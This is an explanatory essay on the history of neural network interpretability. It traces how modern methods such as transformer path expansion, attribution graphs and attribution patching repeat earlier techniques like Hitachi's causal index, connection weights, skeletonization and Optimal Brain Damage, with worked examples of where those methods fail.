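# Rediscovered ideas in neural network interpretability, and what was forgotten between the first and second discovery

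## The two periods of research, and what counts as a rediscovery

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network has learned and how it turns inputs into outputs. The work falls into two main periods. From about 1986 to 2000, researchers studied small networks, often with only tens of units between input and output. Since about 2012, they have studied far larger ones, at first mostly for recognising images and later for processing language. Several methods from the later period repeat ones that other researchers had published or patented by 1995, and some of the older papers had already reported where the method fails.

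### Units, weights and training

A neural network is a calculation made of many copies of one small step. Each step happens at a unit and produces a number, the unit's activation. Connections link the units, and each connection has its own number, called a weight. To get a unit's activation, a computer multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight on the connection, adds up the products, and puts the total through a fixed curve. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) used the S-shaped curve y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the total and y is the activation. A very negative total gives an activation near 0, and a large positive total gives one near 1. Most units also have a bias, a constant added to the total, which makes the unit easier or harder to switch on.

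Units usually sit in layers. The input layer takes in the data, the output layer gives the answer, and the units in between are called hidden units. People choose what the input and output units stand for, but not the hidden ones. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) explained in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that the learning procedure has to determine when each hidden unit should be active, and therefore what it represents. Interpretability is largely the work of finding out, after training, what the hidden units represent.

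Training sets the weights, which start as small random numbers. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired output, and measures the error E as half the sum of the squared differences. For each weight w, it then calculates the derivative ∂E/∂w, which is how fast the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally, it moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error, by −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small constant. Back-propagation, the subject of the 1986 paper, finds all these derivatives efficiently. It starts at the output layer and works backwards, calculating each layer's derivatives from those of the layer above.

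### Small networks, read by hand

One of the two networks that Rumelhart and colleagues trained shows how much a person could learn about a network just by looking at its weights. It had six inputs, each on or off, two hidden units and one output, and was trained to detect whether the pattern of inputs was symmetrical about the middle. It learned to do this after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. One hidden unit ended up with weights of 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2.

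This hidden unit's weights are equal and opposite at mirror-image positions, so a symmetrical pattern always adds up to zero. With the first and last inputs on, for example, the total is 14.2 − 14.2 = 0, while the asymmetrical pattern with the first and fifth on gives 14.2 + 3.6 = 17.8. The sizes 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2 are in a ratio of roughly 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible patterns on one side gives a different sum, which only its mirror image on the other side can cancel. The other hidden unit has nearly the same weights with the signs reversed, so any asymmetrical pattern turns on one of the two units, which suppresses the output. A symmetrical pattern leaves both off, because their biases are negative, and the output unit's positive bias then switches it on.

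The other network learned facts about two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. It trained on 100 of the 104 facts available and got the remaining four right. Each person had a separate input unit, and these units fed a group of six hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues examined the weights into that group and found one unit that mostly separated English from Italian, one that represented a person's generation and one that represented the branch of the family. None of this was explicit in the input. To make the weights easier to read, they had shrunk every weight by 0.2% after each change, so that a weight stayed large only if it helped reduce the network's error.

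In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) give a short history of the field and call the 1986 paper "arguably" the first mechanistic interpretability study. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. Whether the 1986 paper qualifies depends on how strictly one defines the term. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four meanings in use, ranging from any work on interpreting AI models to explanations that identify causes inside the network. They also describe a stricter proposal, under which an explanation must give a complete causal path from input to output, and point out that most early work called mechanistic would not meet this standard. The account of the symmetry network seems to meet it, but a complete account was possible because the network is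 tiny. The paper's main purpose was to present a learning procedure, and reading the weights was a way to show that the hidden units had learned something sensible.

Reading networks by hand proved difficult almost immediately. Sejnowski and Rosenberg built NETtalk, a network that turned English spelling into speech sounds. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights, including biases. They recorded the activations of the hidden units for each letter of each word. A few units had a clear meaning, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once. Sejnowski and Rosenberg then trained three networks from different random starting weights. The networks ended up with completely different weights, and the researchers could not find units in different networks that did the same job.

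The grouping did carry over. Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the hidden activations for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, and sorted the averages by similarity. All three networks separated vowels from consonants and arranged the rest in much the same way. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that the stable facts about a network lie in groups of units, not in single units or connections. This finding dates from a year after the symmetry network, and it is awkward for anyone who hopes to explain a network one unit at a time.

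Some researchers also dealt with size by pruning their networks, removing units or connections until what was left was small enough to read. Others stopped reading the weights and used programs to convert the network into a more familiar form. According to Baron's survey from the time, *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, the early studies of internal representations were interesting but each was tied to one domain, so people looked for knowledge in a more general form, such as the rules of an expert system. Thrun extracted if-then rules in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) used a program that queried a network and built a decision tree that approximated its answers. Other researchers took networks that read sequences and extracted automata,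 which describe a network as a set of states with rules for moving between them.

According to Mueller and colleagues, most of this work ended because networks grew. Larger networks encoded more rules, and past a certain size a list of rules was no easier to understand than the network. In the 2000s researchers turned to visualisation. Mueller and colleagues also write that researchers of the time had not yet adopted methods that change something inside the network to see what happens. That is broadly true of NETtalk. Sejnowski and Rosenberg did damage their network, but by adding random amounts to all the weights at once. This tests how robust the network is but doesn't show what any particular unit does.

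### Large networks, and a new name

The later period begins with AlexNet, an image-recognition network released in 2012. Mueller and colleagues write that until then, researchers tended to build their own model for each study. Afterwards, many groups worked on the same few large models, which performed much better but were much harder to understand. The old rule-extraction methods either did not scale to networks of this size or gave results that people struggled to interpret.

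So researchers began looking inside networks again, with better tools. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of what AlexNet's units responded to and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. Others drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to the output. For language, the turning point was the transformer, a network design from 2017 that soon led to the first successful large language models. Many researchers studied these models with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a chosen property, such as a word's grammatical category, from a network's activations. A probe can show that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. Around 2017 and 2018, some groups began to change activations directly and measure the effect on the output.

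The term "mechanistic interpretability" came out of the work on images. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to Chris Olah and the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers began publishing in March 2020. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which many people distrusted by then. In 2021 members of the group, by then at the AI company Anthropic, turned to language models and gave the first explicit definition of the term, comparing the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

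Language researchers had been probing and intervening on such models for years before the newcomers arrived, and many of them criticised the newcomers for "rediscovering" methods already in use, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts. The gap between a first and a second discovery can therefore be as short as three or four years, but more had time to be forgotten in the cases that go back to the 1980s and 1990s.

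### Likeness and descent

A more recent history, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), counts Hinton's work of 1986 and the automata that Giles and colleagues extracted in 1992 as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, although both predate the term by decades. It describes sparse autoencoders, a current tool for splitting activations into simpler pieces, as built directly on decades of earlier work on sparse coding, but says only that the search for circuits in large language models "resonates" with the extraction of automata.

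Two judgements are involved here, and it helps to make them separately. One is about how alike the two methods are, and there are three degrees:

- **The same procedure.** If a researcher in 1990 and another in 2021 each multiply the weights along every path from an input to an output and add up the products (a total known in the older literature as the causal index), they have done the same arithmetic, whatever they call it.
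- **The same principle at a new scale.** Sejnowski and Rosenberg went through 80 hidden units looking for ones tied to particular letters or sounds, and in 2015 Karpathy and colleagues went through the units of much larger language networks and found some that tracked quotation marks and brackets.
- **A resemblance only.** An extracted automaton and a circuit both describe what goes on inside a network, but the automaton is a new object that imitates the network, while the circuit is a piece of the network itself.

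How closely two ideas match determines how much of the older experience still applies. If the procedure is the same, a weakness found in 1990 is still there, provided the newer networks share whatever property caused it. If only the principle is the same, researchers have to check whether the weakness also occurs in larger networks. A mere resemblance may suggest where to look for weaknesses, but it is poor evidence that they exist.

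The other judgement is whether the later authors drew on the earlier work. If they did and said so, as with sparse autoencoders and sparse coding, the later method is an acknowledged descendant, however similar the two are. A rediscovery is a later method that repeats an earlier one without drawing on it. For example, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently discovered variants of their back-propagation procedure. Such repetition is common in science and doesn't discredit anyone. Merton (1963), a sociologist who studied multiple discoveries, noted that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered the fact that such discoveries occur, and added that the point was not to ask who said it first.

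### What a missing citation can prove

It is much harder to show that a later paper drew on an earlier one than to show that the two are alike. The later paper's reference list can mislead, though it is the obvious place to check. The 1986 paper, for example, lists only four references, which include Le Cun but not Parker. But the text mentions Parker's work as a personal communication, so the authors plainly knew of it.

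Kochen (1987), in *How Well Do We Acknowledge Intellectual Debts?*, sorted the reasons a paper might fail to cite work it should have cited. The authors may have searched the literature badly or not at all. They may have had the relevant work available but not read or used it. Or they may have looked at it and left it out through carelessness, because they did not understand it, because they thought it not worth citing, or to claim priority. Authors in this last group knew of the earlier work, but readers see the same missing citation in every case.

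Kochen also sent a questionnaire to sixty university teachers in mathematics, history and psychology, and got 21 usable replies. Ten respondents said that the most recent article they had read left out relevant earlier work. The sample is tiny, and respondents were judging omissions in their own specialities, sometimes of their own papers, so the figure is at best a rough sign that such gaps are common. Better evidence comes from comparing the content of articles with their references. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010), in *Problems of citation analysis*, did this for biogeography, the study of where species live, and found that most of the influence on an article goes uncited. Scientific American's *What's wrong with citation analysis* reports that, across their series of studies, about 30% of influences were cited. That figure can't be assumed to hold for machine learning, where citation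 habits may differ, but it would be surprising if the field were free of the problem.

A method can also descend from an older one that its authors have never heard of. Once a review has covered a finding, later authors often cite the review instead of the original, and the idea may pass through several papers until nobody using it knows where it started. Conversely, a citation does not by itself establish descent. One of Kochen's respondents complained of "protective" citation, in which authors list a work without taking any account of its argument.

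Calling a case independent therefore requires evidence beyond the missing citation, such as a statement by the later authors that they found the older work only afterwards. Often there is no such statement, and the reference list then shows only that the later authors did not cite the earlier work. They may or may not have known about it.

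## Multiplying weights along paths from input to output

The causal index goes back at least to a patent application that Hitachi filed in March 1989, based on work on water purification plants. Operators add flocculant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together and sink, and have to decide how much the raw water needs. In unusual conditions they relied on experience, and good results were hard to sustain. Baba, Enbutsu and colleagues (1996), in *Supporting method and system for process operation*, proposed training a neural network on data from days when the treatment had gone well. The 1996 date is for one European version. The record for its parent patent, *Supporting method and system for process control* (1998), lists an international publication in September 1990, so the method was public by then.

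One of the networks had five inputs (the water's temperature, turbidity, alkalinity, pH and flow rate), three hidden units and one output, the dose of flocculant. After it was trained on ten days of data, its doses for the other 355 days of the year were off by about 20% on average. With earlier measurements as extra inputs and a separate network for rainy weather, the error fell to 7%. Ordinary regression on the whole year's data had an error of 14%.

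The inventors also suspected that the plant's records contained relations no operator had noticed, and they wanted to get these out of the trained network. A single weight is not much use for this, because an input affects the output through several hidden units at once. Baba and colleagues therefore defined a "causality index" that covers all the routes together. Leaving aside a complication about signs, it is

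I_ji = Σ_k W_jk · W_ki

Here W_ki is the weight from input i to hidden unit k, W_jk is the weight from hidden unit k to output j, and the sum runs over all hidden units.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first input has weights of 2 and −1 to the two hidden units, the second input has weights of 0.5 and 3, and the hidden units have weights of 1.5 and −1 to the output. The first input's index is 2 × 1.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 4. The second input's index is 0.5 × 1.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2.25. So increasing the first input should raise the output, and increasing the second by the same amount should lower it a bit more than half as much.

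The patents are inconsistent about signs. The American version of *Supporting method and system for process operation* claims the plain sum. The European description puts absolute-value bars in the formula and takes the direction of the effect from the sign of the product of the two weights. That rule works if all the paths have the same sign, but the second input in the example has one positive path and one negative path, so the rule doesn't determine the direction of its effect.

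If an index exceeded a set threshold, the system asked the operator whether the relation was real. Confirmed relations went into a knowledge base as if-then rules. The system kept the others as candidates and asked again if the pattern kept occurring. If the index was low, the system could delete the connection to make the network faster. Baba and colleagues also described an automatic version that skipped the questions, which seems riskier because the index measures a relation in the network that may not hold in the plant. A network trained on ten days of data could easily pick up two things that happened together by chance.

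### What the sum measures

Suppose each unit passed its total on unchanged, without the S-shaped curve. The network would then be linear, and raising an input by 1 would change the output by exactly the causal index. With the curve in place, the chain rule of calculus gives the effect of a small change in the input:

∂y_j/∂x_i = s′_j · Σ_k W_jk · s′_k · W_ki

This is the same sum, except that each path's product is also multiplied by the slope s′ of the curve at every unit the path passes through. The slope of the S-shaped curve is 0.25 when a unit's total is zero, and close to zero when the unit is almost fully on or off. A path with very large weights can therefore add almost nothing to the sum. The plain index treats every slope as equal, so it misses this effect.

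Hitachi had a version with the slopes by September 1991, when it filed *Plant operation support system* (1996) in the United States. This patent multiplies the weights along each path by the slope at each unit, though it also allows a fixed value in place of the slope. To make the network's advice more persuasive, the operator's screen would show the recommended dose and the inputs that contributed most to it. The system selected these inputs by comparing the absolute value of each input's sum over its paths with a threshold.

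The later patent also reports a problem with interpreting trained networks. Training sometimes produced weights that contradicted the relations in the plant's own records, or relations that did not matter for the prediction. The patent proposes penalising the square of each path sum during training, so that the network keeps only the relations it needs. Rumelhart and colleagues had shrunk individual weights for a similar reason, but Hitachi's penalty applied to the whole path from input to output.

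### From student grades to ecology

At the University of New South Wales, Gedeon and Turner (*Explaining student grades predicted by a neural network*, 1993) trained a network to predict students' final grades in a large computer science course. It used marks from during the term but not the exam, which made up 60% of the grade. The predictions were meant to help students improve, but a predicted grade alone didn't show them what to change, so Gedeon and Turner added a procedure that explained each prediction.

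*Extracting Classification Rules for SARS-CoV-1 from A Neural Network* (Wei, 2021) describes their procedure and tries it on medical records. It uses the version with slopes, which it calls the "causal index". For each output, Wei averages all the input examples that switch the output on and calculates the derivative at that average. Inputs with a large index count as important. To turn them into rules, Wei varies one important input at a time and looks for the value where the derivative reaches zero.

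Wei's network had 23 inputs and two hidden units, and it sorted patients into four groups with 100% accuracy on the test data. The rules from the causal index matched the network's output only 57.6% of the time. Wei blames the way the data encoded each measurement. Blood pressure, for example, had three inputs, for slight, medium and high. The "medium" input is low both when the pressure is normal and when it is very high, so a rule with one cut-off on that input can't separate the two. A decision tree reached 100%, but Wei took it from another network that had only two inputs, so this isn't a fair comparison. The work was a student project on one dataset, which makes it weak evidence about how often the method fails, but the explanation for the failure is convincing.

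Business researchers applied a similar measure to the introduction of new products. Mak and Blanning (1998) approximated the rate of change of a network's output with respect to each input, and also split the result by hidden unit.

Ecologists mostly used a variant that Garson published in 1991. It takes the absolute values of the weights and scales the result so that each input gets a share of the total importance. In the example above, absolute values alone would give the first input 3 + 1 = 4 and the second 0.75 + 3 = 3.75, so the inputs look almost equally important and the direction of each effect is lost. In 2002 Olden and Jackson restored the signs with what they called connection weights, which are the plain sums in the Hitachi claim. They also introduced a randomisation test, which shows how large the sums get when the network is trained on shuffled data.

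By then ecologists had several ways to rank the inputs of a network and little reason to trust one over another. A 2003 study had compared eight methods on real data, for which nobody knew the true ranking. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, instead simulated data using numerical relationships they had chosen. They trained networks on these data, ranked the inputs with each method, and compared each ranking with the correct one.

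The connection weights method did best, with an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Connection weights was also the only method that consistently got the whole ranking right. The others found only the first few important inputs, or none. Garson's method came last, although ecologists used it most.

This is the strongest evidence for the plain sum. The design is good because it compares the ranking with a known answer instead of relying on arguments about which ranking looks sensible. But the result holds only for relationships like those in the simulation. If an input always pushes the output the same way, its positive and negative paths add up to a clear total. A method tested only on such inputs would score well without its main weakness being exposed.

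### When the paths cancel

The weakness appears in a network with one input and two hidden units. Many modern networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and let the output be h₁ + h₂. For x = 3 the hidden units are 3 and 0, and for x = −3 they are 0 and 3, so the output is always |x|, the size of x without its sign. The causal index is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, which would mean that x has no effect, even though x alone determines the output.

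Using absolute values fixes this case but fails in another. Suppose both hidden units calculate ReLU(x) and the output is h₁ − h₂. The output is always zero, so x has no effect, but the absolute version gives x an index of 2.

| Measure | Output is \|x\| | Output is always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2 | 2 |
| Sum with slopes, at x = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum with slopes, at x = −3 | −1 | 0 |

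Only the version with slopes gets both networks right, because it lets the answer vary with the input instead of giving one answer for the whole network. Averaging it over positive and negative inputs produces a single number, but for the |x| network that number is again zero. Splitting the sum by hidden unit, as Mak and Blanning did, helps more because it shows both the +1 and −1 paths.

Trained networks can have the same structure. The symmetry detector of Rumelhart and colleagues had two hidden units with nearly opposite weights, both of which suppressed the output. If they suppress it about equally, each of the six inputs has two paths that almost cancel. The plain index would then be close to zero for all six, even though the network depends on all of them. Hitachi's training penalty has the same flaw, because training can reduce the square of a path sum to zero by making the paths cancel,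 without weakening any of them.

In a discussion with the user rboire on the forum of the statistics company SAS, Wendy Czika of SAS advised against measuring importance from weights, because completely different sets of weights can produce the same model. Some of these differences leave every path product unchanged, such as doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Other differences change the causal index. For x between −1 and 1, the formula 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1 also gives |x|, but the causal index of that network is 2 − 1 = 1, and its mirror image has an index of −1. Three networks that behave identically on this range therefore have indices of 0, 1 and −1, so the index depends on the particular arrangement of weights, and we can learn little from it about the function that the network computes.

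### Path expansion in transformers

The same multiplication reappeared in 2021 in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own result to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head calculates how much to take from each earlier token, and these amounts are its attention pattern.

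Adding to the stream creates many routes through the model, because information can pass through a layer or go around it. Suppose the stream holds a single number x. The first layer adds a times the number it finds, and the second layer adds b times the number it finds. The result is

(1 + b)(1 + a)x = x + ax + bx + abx

One of the four paths goes around both layers, two go through a single layer each, and one goes through both. Path expansion means multiplying out the model this way and studying the terms separately. In a real transformer, a and b stand for matrices, but the step is the same.

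Elhage and colleagues worked with small models that had only attention layers. With one such layer, the scores for the next token are

W_U W_E x_now + Σ_h Σ_t A_h,t · W_U W_OV,h W_E x_t

In this formula, W_E turns a token into a list of numbers in the stream, and W_U turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. The first term is the direct path from the current token. In the second term, W_OV,h describes what head h copies from a token, and A_h,t is the share of the head's attention that goes to token t.

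Multiplying two weight matrices computes the older index. The entry in row j and column i of the product is Σ_k W_jk · W_ki, which is the Hitachi formula. The matrix W_U W_OV,h W_E is therefore a huge table of causal indices, one for each pair of an earlier token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues read these tables and found, for example, heads that mostly copy, raising the score of whatever token they attend to.

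The tables can also reveal mistakes that a model is bound to make. For example, a head might look back at "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raise the scores of "mind" and "bay" to complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Which scores it raises depends only on "keep", so it also raises "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at".

This expansion is more trustworthy than the Hitachi index because, once the attention patterns are fixed, the scores are a linear function of the tokens. The path products are then exact contributions for that input. If two paths cancel, they also cancel in the model, and the expansion still lists them separately.

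The path products don't explain the hard part, which is why a head attended to one token and not another. That depends on the attention patterns in A, which are strongly nonlinear in the input. Elhage and colleagues studied these patterns separately. Practical models also have layers of ordinary hidden units between the attention layers, and the |x| problem returns there. The number of paths also grows exponentially with depth. With 12 heads in each layer, two attention layers give 13² = 169 paths, while 12 layers give 13¹², or about 23 trillion.

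### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are meant to handle the ordinary hidden units. Barez and colleagues cite Ameisen and colleagues (2025) as a recent example of finding circuits in large language models, and their 2026 survey has a section on doing this with replacement models. A replacement model is a second network that imitates the first but has more interpretable parts. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the layers of hidden units with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder has a very large number of units, called features, but only a few are active at a time. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

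They then build a graph for a single prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and keep its attention patterns fixed. The scaling factors that the model uses to normalise the stream stay fixed too.
2. Add an error term wherever the replacement's result differs from the original's, so that the two match exactly on this prompt.
3. For each pair of active features, multiply the activation of the earlier one by the total weight of all the direct routes to the later one. This product is the edge between them.
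4. Remove the features and edges that contribute little to the output, and read what remains.

Because the nonlinearities between features are now held fixed, the edges into a feature and its bias sum exactly to the feature's pre-activation. For the |x| network at x = 3, the method would give a graph with one path, through h₁, contributing 3, because h₂ is off. At x = −3, the path would run through h₂ instead. Both graphs are correct, and the two paths don't cancel because only one is active for each input.

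With ReLU, fixing which units are active is the same as using the slopes, since the slope is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. In this respect, attribution graphs are closer to Hitachi's second patent than to its first. They are also used in a similar way, to show a person the network's answer together with the internal connections that produced it.

Several of the old weaknesses remain. A graph holds for only one prompt, and a small change to the prompt can switch on a feature that the graph leaves out. In the |x| network, a graph made at x = 0.1 contains only h₁. Using it to predict the output at x = −3 gives −3, but the true output is 3. Combining many graphs into one general description does not easily solve this, because signed contributions from different prompts can cancel, just as paths did in the original index.

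Cancellation can also happen within a single edge, which adds up all the direct routes between two features. If one attention head contributes +5 and another −5, the edge is zero and the graph shows no connection. Yet switching off either head would cause a large change.

For the pruning in the last step, Ameisen and colleagues make the opposite choice in the old trade-off. They take the absolute values of the edges, scale the edges entering each feature so that they add up to 1, and sum the products of these shares over all paths to the output. This is very close to what Garson did in 1991. Opposing paths can't cancel in this sum, but a feature whose effects on the output do cancel may stay in the graph and look important. Garson's method did poorly in the test by Olden and colleagues, but that result may not apply to pruning, which only has to keep the right features, not rank them correctly.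 One could test this by building a network with a known mechanism, pruning its graph, and checking which features remain.

Replacement models also add a weakness. The causal index used the network's own weights, whereas an attribution graph uses those of a replacement model, which may compute the same output differently. Error terms make the totals agree on the chosen prompt, but they are themselves unexplained, so a graph explains little when they account for much of the effect.

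### How close the methods are, and who knew of whom

The Hitachi claim and Olden and Jackson's connection weights are the same procedure. So are the second patent's version with slopes and the causal index as Wei describes it. Path expansion repeats the procedure for each term, but it uses whole matrices and includes attention patterns, which have no counterpart in the older networks. Both path expansion and attribution graphs therefore apply the same principle at a new scale. The older work's findings about cancellation apply directly wherever someone adds up signed paths, but they have to be tested again where attention or a replacement model comes in between.

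It is harder to tell whether the later methods derive from the earlier one. Gedeon and Turner presented their work three years after Baba and colleagues' text on a "causality index" became public, and the nearly identical name of their measure makes a direct link likely but doesn't prove one. R Documentation's *olden*, the manual page for a program that calculates connection weights by the ecologists' method, lists Garson's article, a 1995 paper by Goh on modelling complex systems, and the two papers by Olden and colleagues. The ecologists may have reached the plain sum by correcting Garson's method, without drawing on Hitachi's work.

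Other researchers were also unlikely to look in a patent. In its search report on the application by Baba and colleagues, the European Patent Office treated extracting causal relations and controlling a plant as two separate inventions. Yet it classified the whole application under control systems, and the three documents cited in the report concern voluntary movement, robotic welding and process control.

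For transformers, the link to the older index is unproven. The history by Barez and colleagues goes back to 1969 work on the limits of simple networks, but it includes no method that sums products of weights along paths. This omission is consistent with the field having forgotten the older index, but it doesn't show what Elhage and colleagues knew in 2021. They could easily have arrived at path expansion on their own, since anyone who writes a network as a product of matrices can multiply it out.

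## Switching units off, and estimating the effect from a derivative

The causal index scores an input by the weights on its paths. Mozer and Smolensky (1989), in *Skeletonization*, gave four reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights may hardly matter. Its effects may cancel out. The units it feeds may already be almost fully on or off, or they may have only weak connections to the rest of the network. The unit's own activation may be nearly constant, so a bias could replace it. The first two problems also mislead the plain causal index.

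They proposed removing the unit instead. A unit's relevance, ρ, is the network's error without the unit minus the error with it. Researchers now call this kind of experiment ablation, while older papers often call it lesioning, a term from the study of brain damage.

### A gate on every unit

Measuring relevance exactly is slow, because each unit needs its own pass through the training data. With n units and p training patterns, that means running the network about n × p times. Mozer and Smolensky therefore looked for an estimate. They imagined a gate α on each unit, a number that multiplies the unit's activation before it reaches the next layer. At α = 1 the unit works normally, and at α = 0 it is gone, so

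ρ = E(α = 0) − E(α = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂α, with the derivative taken at α = 1

The approximation measures how quickly the error changes as the gate begins to close, and assumes that this rate stays constant until the gate is shut. Back-propagation computes the derivative for every unit at once. The gates are only notation, since the method never changes their values.

In one test, a network had four inputs whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. It needed only the first input, but its weights followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. Relevance singled out the first input more clearly. The exact relevance was 5.36 for that input and close to zero for the others, while the estimated relevance was 0.46 for the first and at most 0.03 in magnitude for the rest. The estimate for the first input was less than a tenth of the exact value, but this did no harm because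 Mozer and Smolensky used only the ranking, to decide which unit to remove next.

### Why they changed the error function

The estimate failed with squared error, which most people used for training. Mozer and Smolensky showed this with a network that had to learn a rule and an exception. The output should be on if inputs A and B are both on, or if all four inputs are off. One hidden unit learned the rule, which by their count covers 15 of the 16 cases, and another learned the exception. With squared error, the estimated relevance was 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, when the rule unit should have scored higher.

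The derivative of a squared error is proportional to the error, so patterns that the network has learned well contribute almost nothing to a relevance estimate based on it. Suppose the output is off by 0.01 on each of the 15 ordinary patterns and by 0.2 on the exception, which the network learns last. The derivatives are 0.02 for each ordinary pattern and 0.4 for the exception, so the exception outweighs the other 15 patterns combined, which total 0.3. Mozer and Smolensky therefore measured relevance with the absolute error |target − output|, whose slope has the same size however small the error gets. With this measure, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. They still trained the network on squared error.

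The problem is more general than this example. Closing a unit's gate scales all its outgoing weights together, so ∂E/∂α = Σ_j w_j · ∂E/∂w_j, where the sum runs over those weights. When training has reached a minimum, every ∂E/∂w_j is zero, so the estimate is zero for every unit, however important. Measuring relevance with a function other than the one used in training avoids this. This advice was easy to find for a while. *Skeletonization* (1995), a page in the manual for the SNNS network simulator, gives the method together with the linear error function.

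Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, dealt with the zero derivative differently. They wanted to delete single weights from a network that read handwritten digits, and used the next term in the expansion of the error. If weight u_i changes by δu_i, then

δE ≈ Σ_i g_i δu_i + ½ Σ_i h_ii δu_i² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} h_ij δu_i δu_j

where g is a first derivative of the error and h a second derivative, or curvature. They made three simplifications. They dropped the g terms because training had finished, ignored the cross terms between pairs of weights, and assumed that terms beyond the quadratic were small. Deleting a weight means δu = −u, so its predicted cost, or saliency, is ½hu². A weight of 2 with curvature 0.01 has a saliency of 0.02, while a weight of 0.5 with curvature 1 has a saliency of 0.125, so the smaller weight is the more important one.

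Le Cun and colleagues then checked the prediction on a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters. The predicted and actual errors agreed until about 800 parameters, or 30%, had been deleted. Beyond that the prediction was too low, which they attributed to the omitted cross terms and higher-order terms. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the cross terms and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removed the wrong weights.

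Mozer and Smolensky mention in *Skeletonization* that Le Cun had independently developed a similar procedure for connections, and Le Cun and colleagues cite their paper.

### Activation patching

Removing a unit can make it look vital even when it carries no information, a flaw that Mozer and Smolensky's own list points to. Suppose a unit's activation is always 1 and its outgoing weight is 5. Setting the unit to zero lowers the next unit's total by 5 for every input, so the error jumps. But adding 5 to the next unit's bias would have the same effect as keeping the unit.

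Activation patching avoids this by replacing an activation with its value from another input. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The researcher runs the model on the changed prompt, puts in one activation from the original run, and measures how far the output moves back towards "Mary". Patching a unit whose activation is constant has no effect, since its old and new values are the same. But the experiment finds only the parts of the model that handle the difference between the two prompts. As Nanda points out, it doesn't show how the model recognises that it should be looking for a name.

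*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the technique, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. Confusion about its origin arose within two years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, a popular guide credited a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, but Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) credits Vig and colleagues.

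Mueller and colleagues write that Vig and colleagues took their approach from the statistics of cause and effect, where researchers had worked out how to measure an effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Activation patching is therefore an acknowledged descendant of causal mediation analysis. It resembles the removal experiments of 1989 in principle, because removal is the special case in which the new value is zero, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP\**.

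### The estimate returns as attribution patching

Exact patching is slow for the same reason as exact removal. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) gives the computation required as n data points times k components. This is the same formula as in 1989, but the numbers are now much larger. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion places to patch a single neuron in the language model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

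Nanda's answer was to estimate all the effects from one derivative. If a is the current activation, a′ the replacement and M the measure of the output, then the change in M is approximately

(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Estimating the effects from a derivative takes two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, however many activations there are. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation 30,000-fold for patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

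To compare this with skeletonization, write the gated activation as αa. By the chain rule, ∂E/∂α = a · ∂E/∂a at α = 1. Mozer and Smolensky's estimate of the effect of removing a unit is therefore

−∂E/∂α = −a · ∂E/∂a = (0 − a) · ∂E/∂a

This is Nanda's formula with a′ = 0 and M = E, so the two procedures are the same for removal. Attribution patching extends the procedure to other replacement values.

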